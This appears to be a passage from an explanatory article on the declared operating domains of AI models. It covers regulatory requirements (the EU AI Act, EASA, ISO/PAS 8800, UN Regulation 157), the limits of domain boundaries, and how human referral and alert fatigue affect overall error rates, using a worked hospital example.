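Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but sets no numerical limit. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This comes close to requiring a declared domain of use. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

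The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that are more detailed than the Act's requirements, in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The industry guidelines, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), were still a draft in August 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish them in June 2026.

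ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, deals with safety risks from AI components in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs from a model as well as design errors and random hardware faults. Covering inadequate outputs matters because a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when its software and hardware work as designed.

### Gaps in the boundary

Separate limits for each variable would include a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, even though that combination is unusual. Meyer and Pebesma note that experts can easily see that a model trained in lowlands should not be used in high mountains, but unfamiliar combinations of variables are much harder to spot. The convex hull of the training data excludes only some of these combinations. Schultz and colleagues describe training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

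When the domain is defined by distance to the nearest training example, one isolated example, perhaps a recording error, can bring its whole neighbourhood into the domain. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts how many training examples lie within the threshold distance. The distance also depends on how each variable is scaled. Taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged, as Meyer and Pebesma point out, but it can strongly change the area of applicability.

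No boundary based on inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift. If a new treatment changes the outlook for patients with the same readings, every patient stays inside the domain while the predictions become wrong. A declared domain can account for this only if it also lists conditions outside the model's inputs, such as the treatment protocol, and someone checks that they still hold.

### When the fallback is worse or too slow

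Selective risk leaves out what happens to the referred cases. In the hospital example, the model would have been wrong on 33 of the 125 cases it referred, or 26%. If doctors get 10% of the referred cases wrong, total errors fall from 58 to about 38. If they get 30% wrong, total errors rise to about 63, although selective risk is still 2.9%. A hospital therefore has to measure its doctors' error rate on the referred cases, which may be much higher than on ordinary ones.

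Sometimes there is no usable fallback. The OECD allows regulators to consider a prediction from outside the applicability domain if, for example, they need a number and no laboratory test is technically possible.

A person may also have too little time to take over. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that the only option for systems that work in milliseconds is something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable way. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, combines referral with an automatic stop. The car prompts the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in that time. This works for boundaries that can be detected in advance, such as the end of a motorway, but not for an unfamiliar object just ahead, and stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

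### Referrals and human attention

People may also stop checking referred cases carefully. In the example, the model would have answered 92 of the 125 referred cases correctly, so doctors who see its answers will find that most referrals were unnecessary. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, as in the earlier detector example, fewer than 2% of alarms may be real.

Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns about drug interactions and doses. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

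Suppose the doctors in the example approve the model's answer without checking in half of the referred cases, and misjudge 10% of the others. Total errors are then about 48 instead of 38, which halves the benefit of referral. Hiding the model's answer would prevent automatic approval, but the doctors would have to work out every referred case themselves. A stricter rule that refers more cases would add to that work, and could make the whole system less safe even as the model's selective risk falls.
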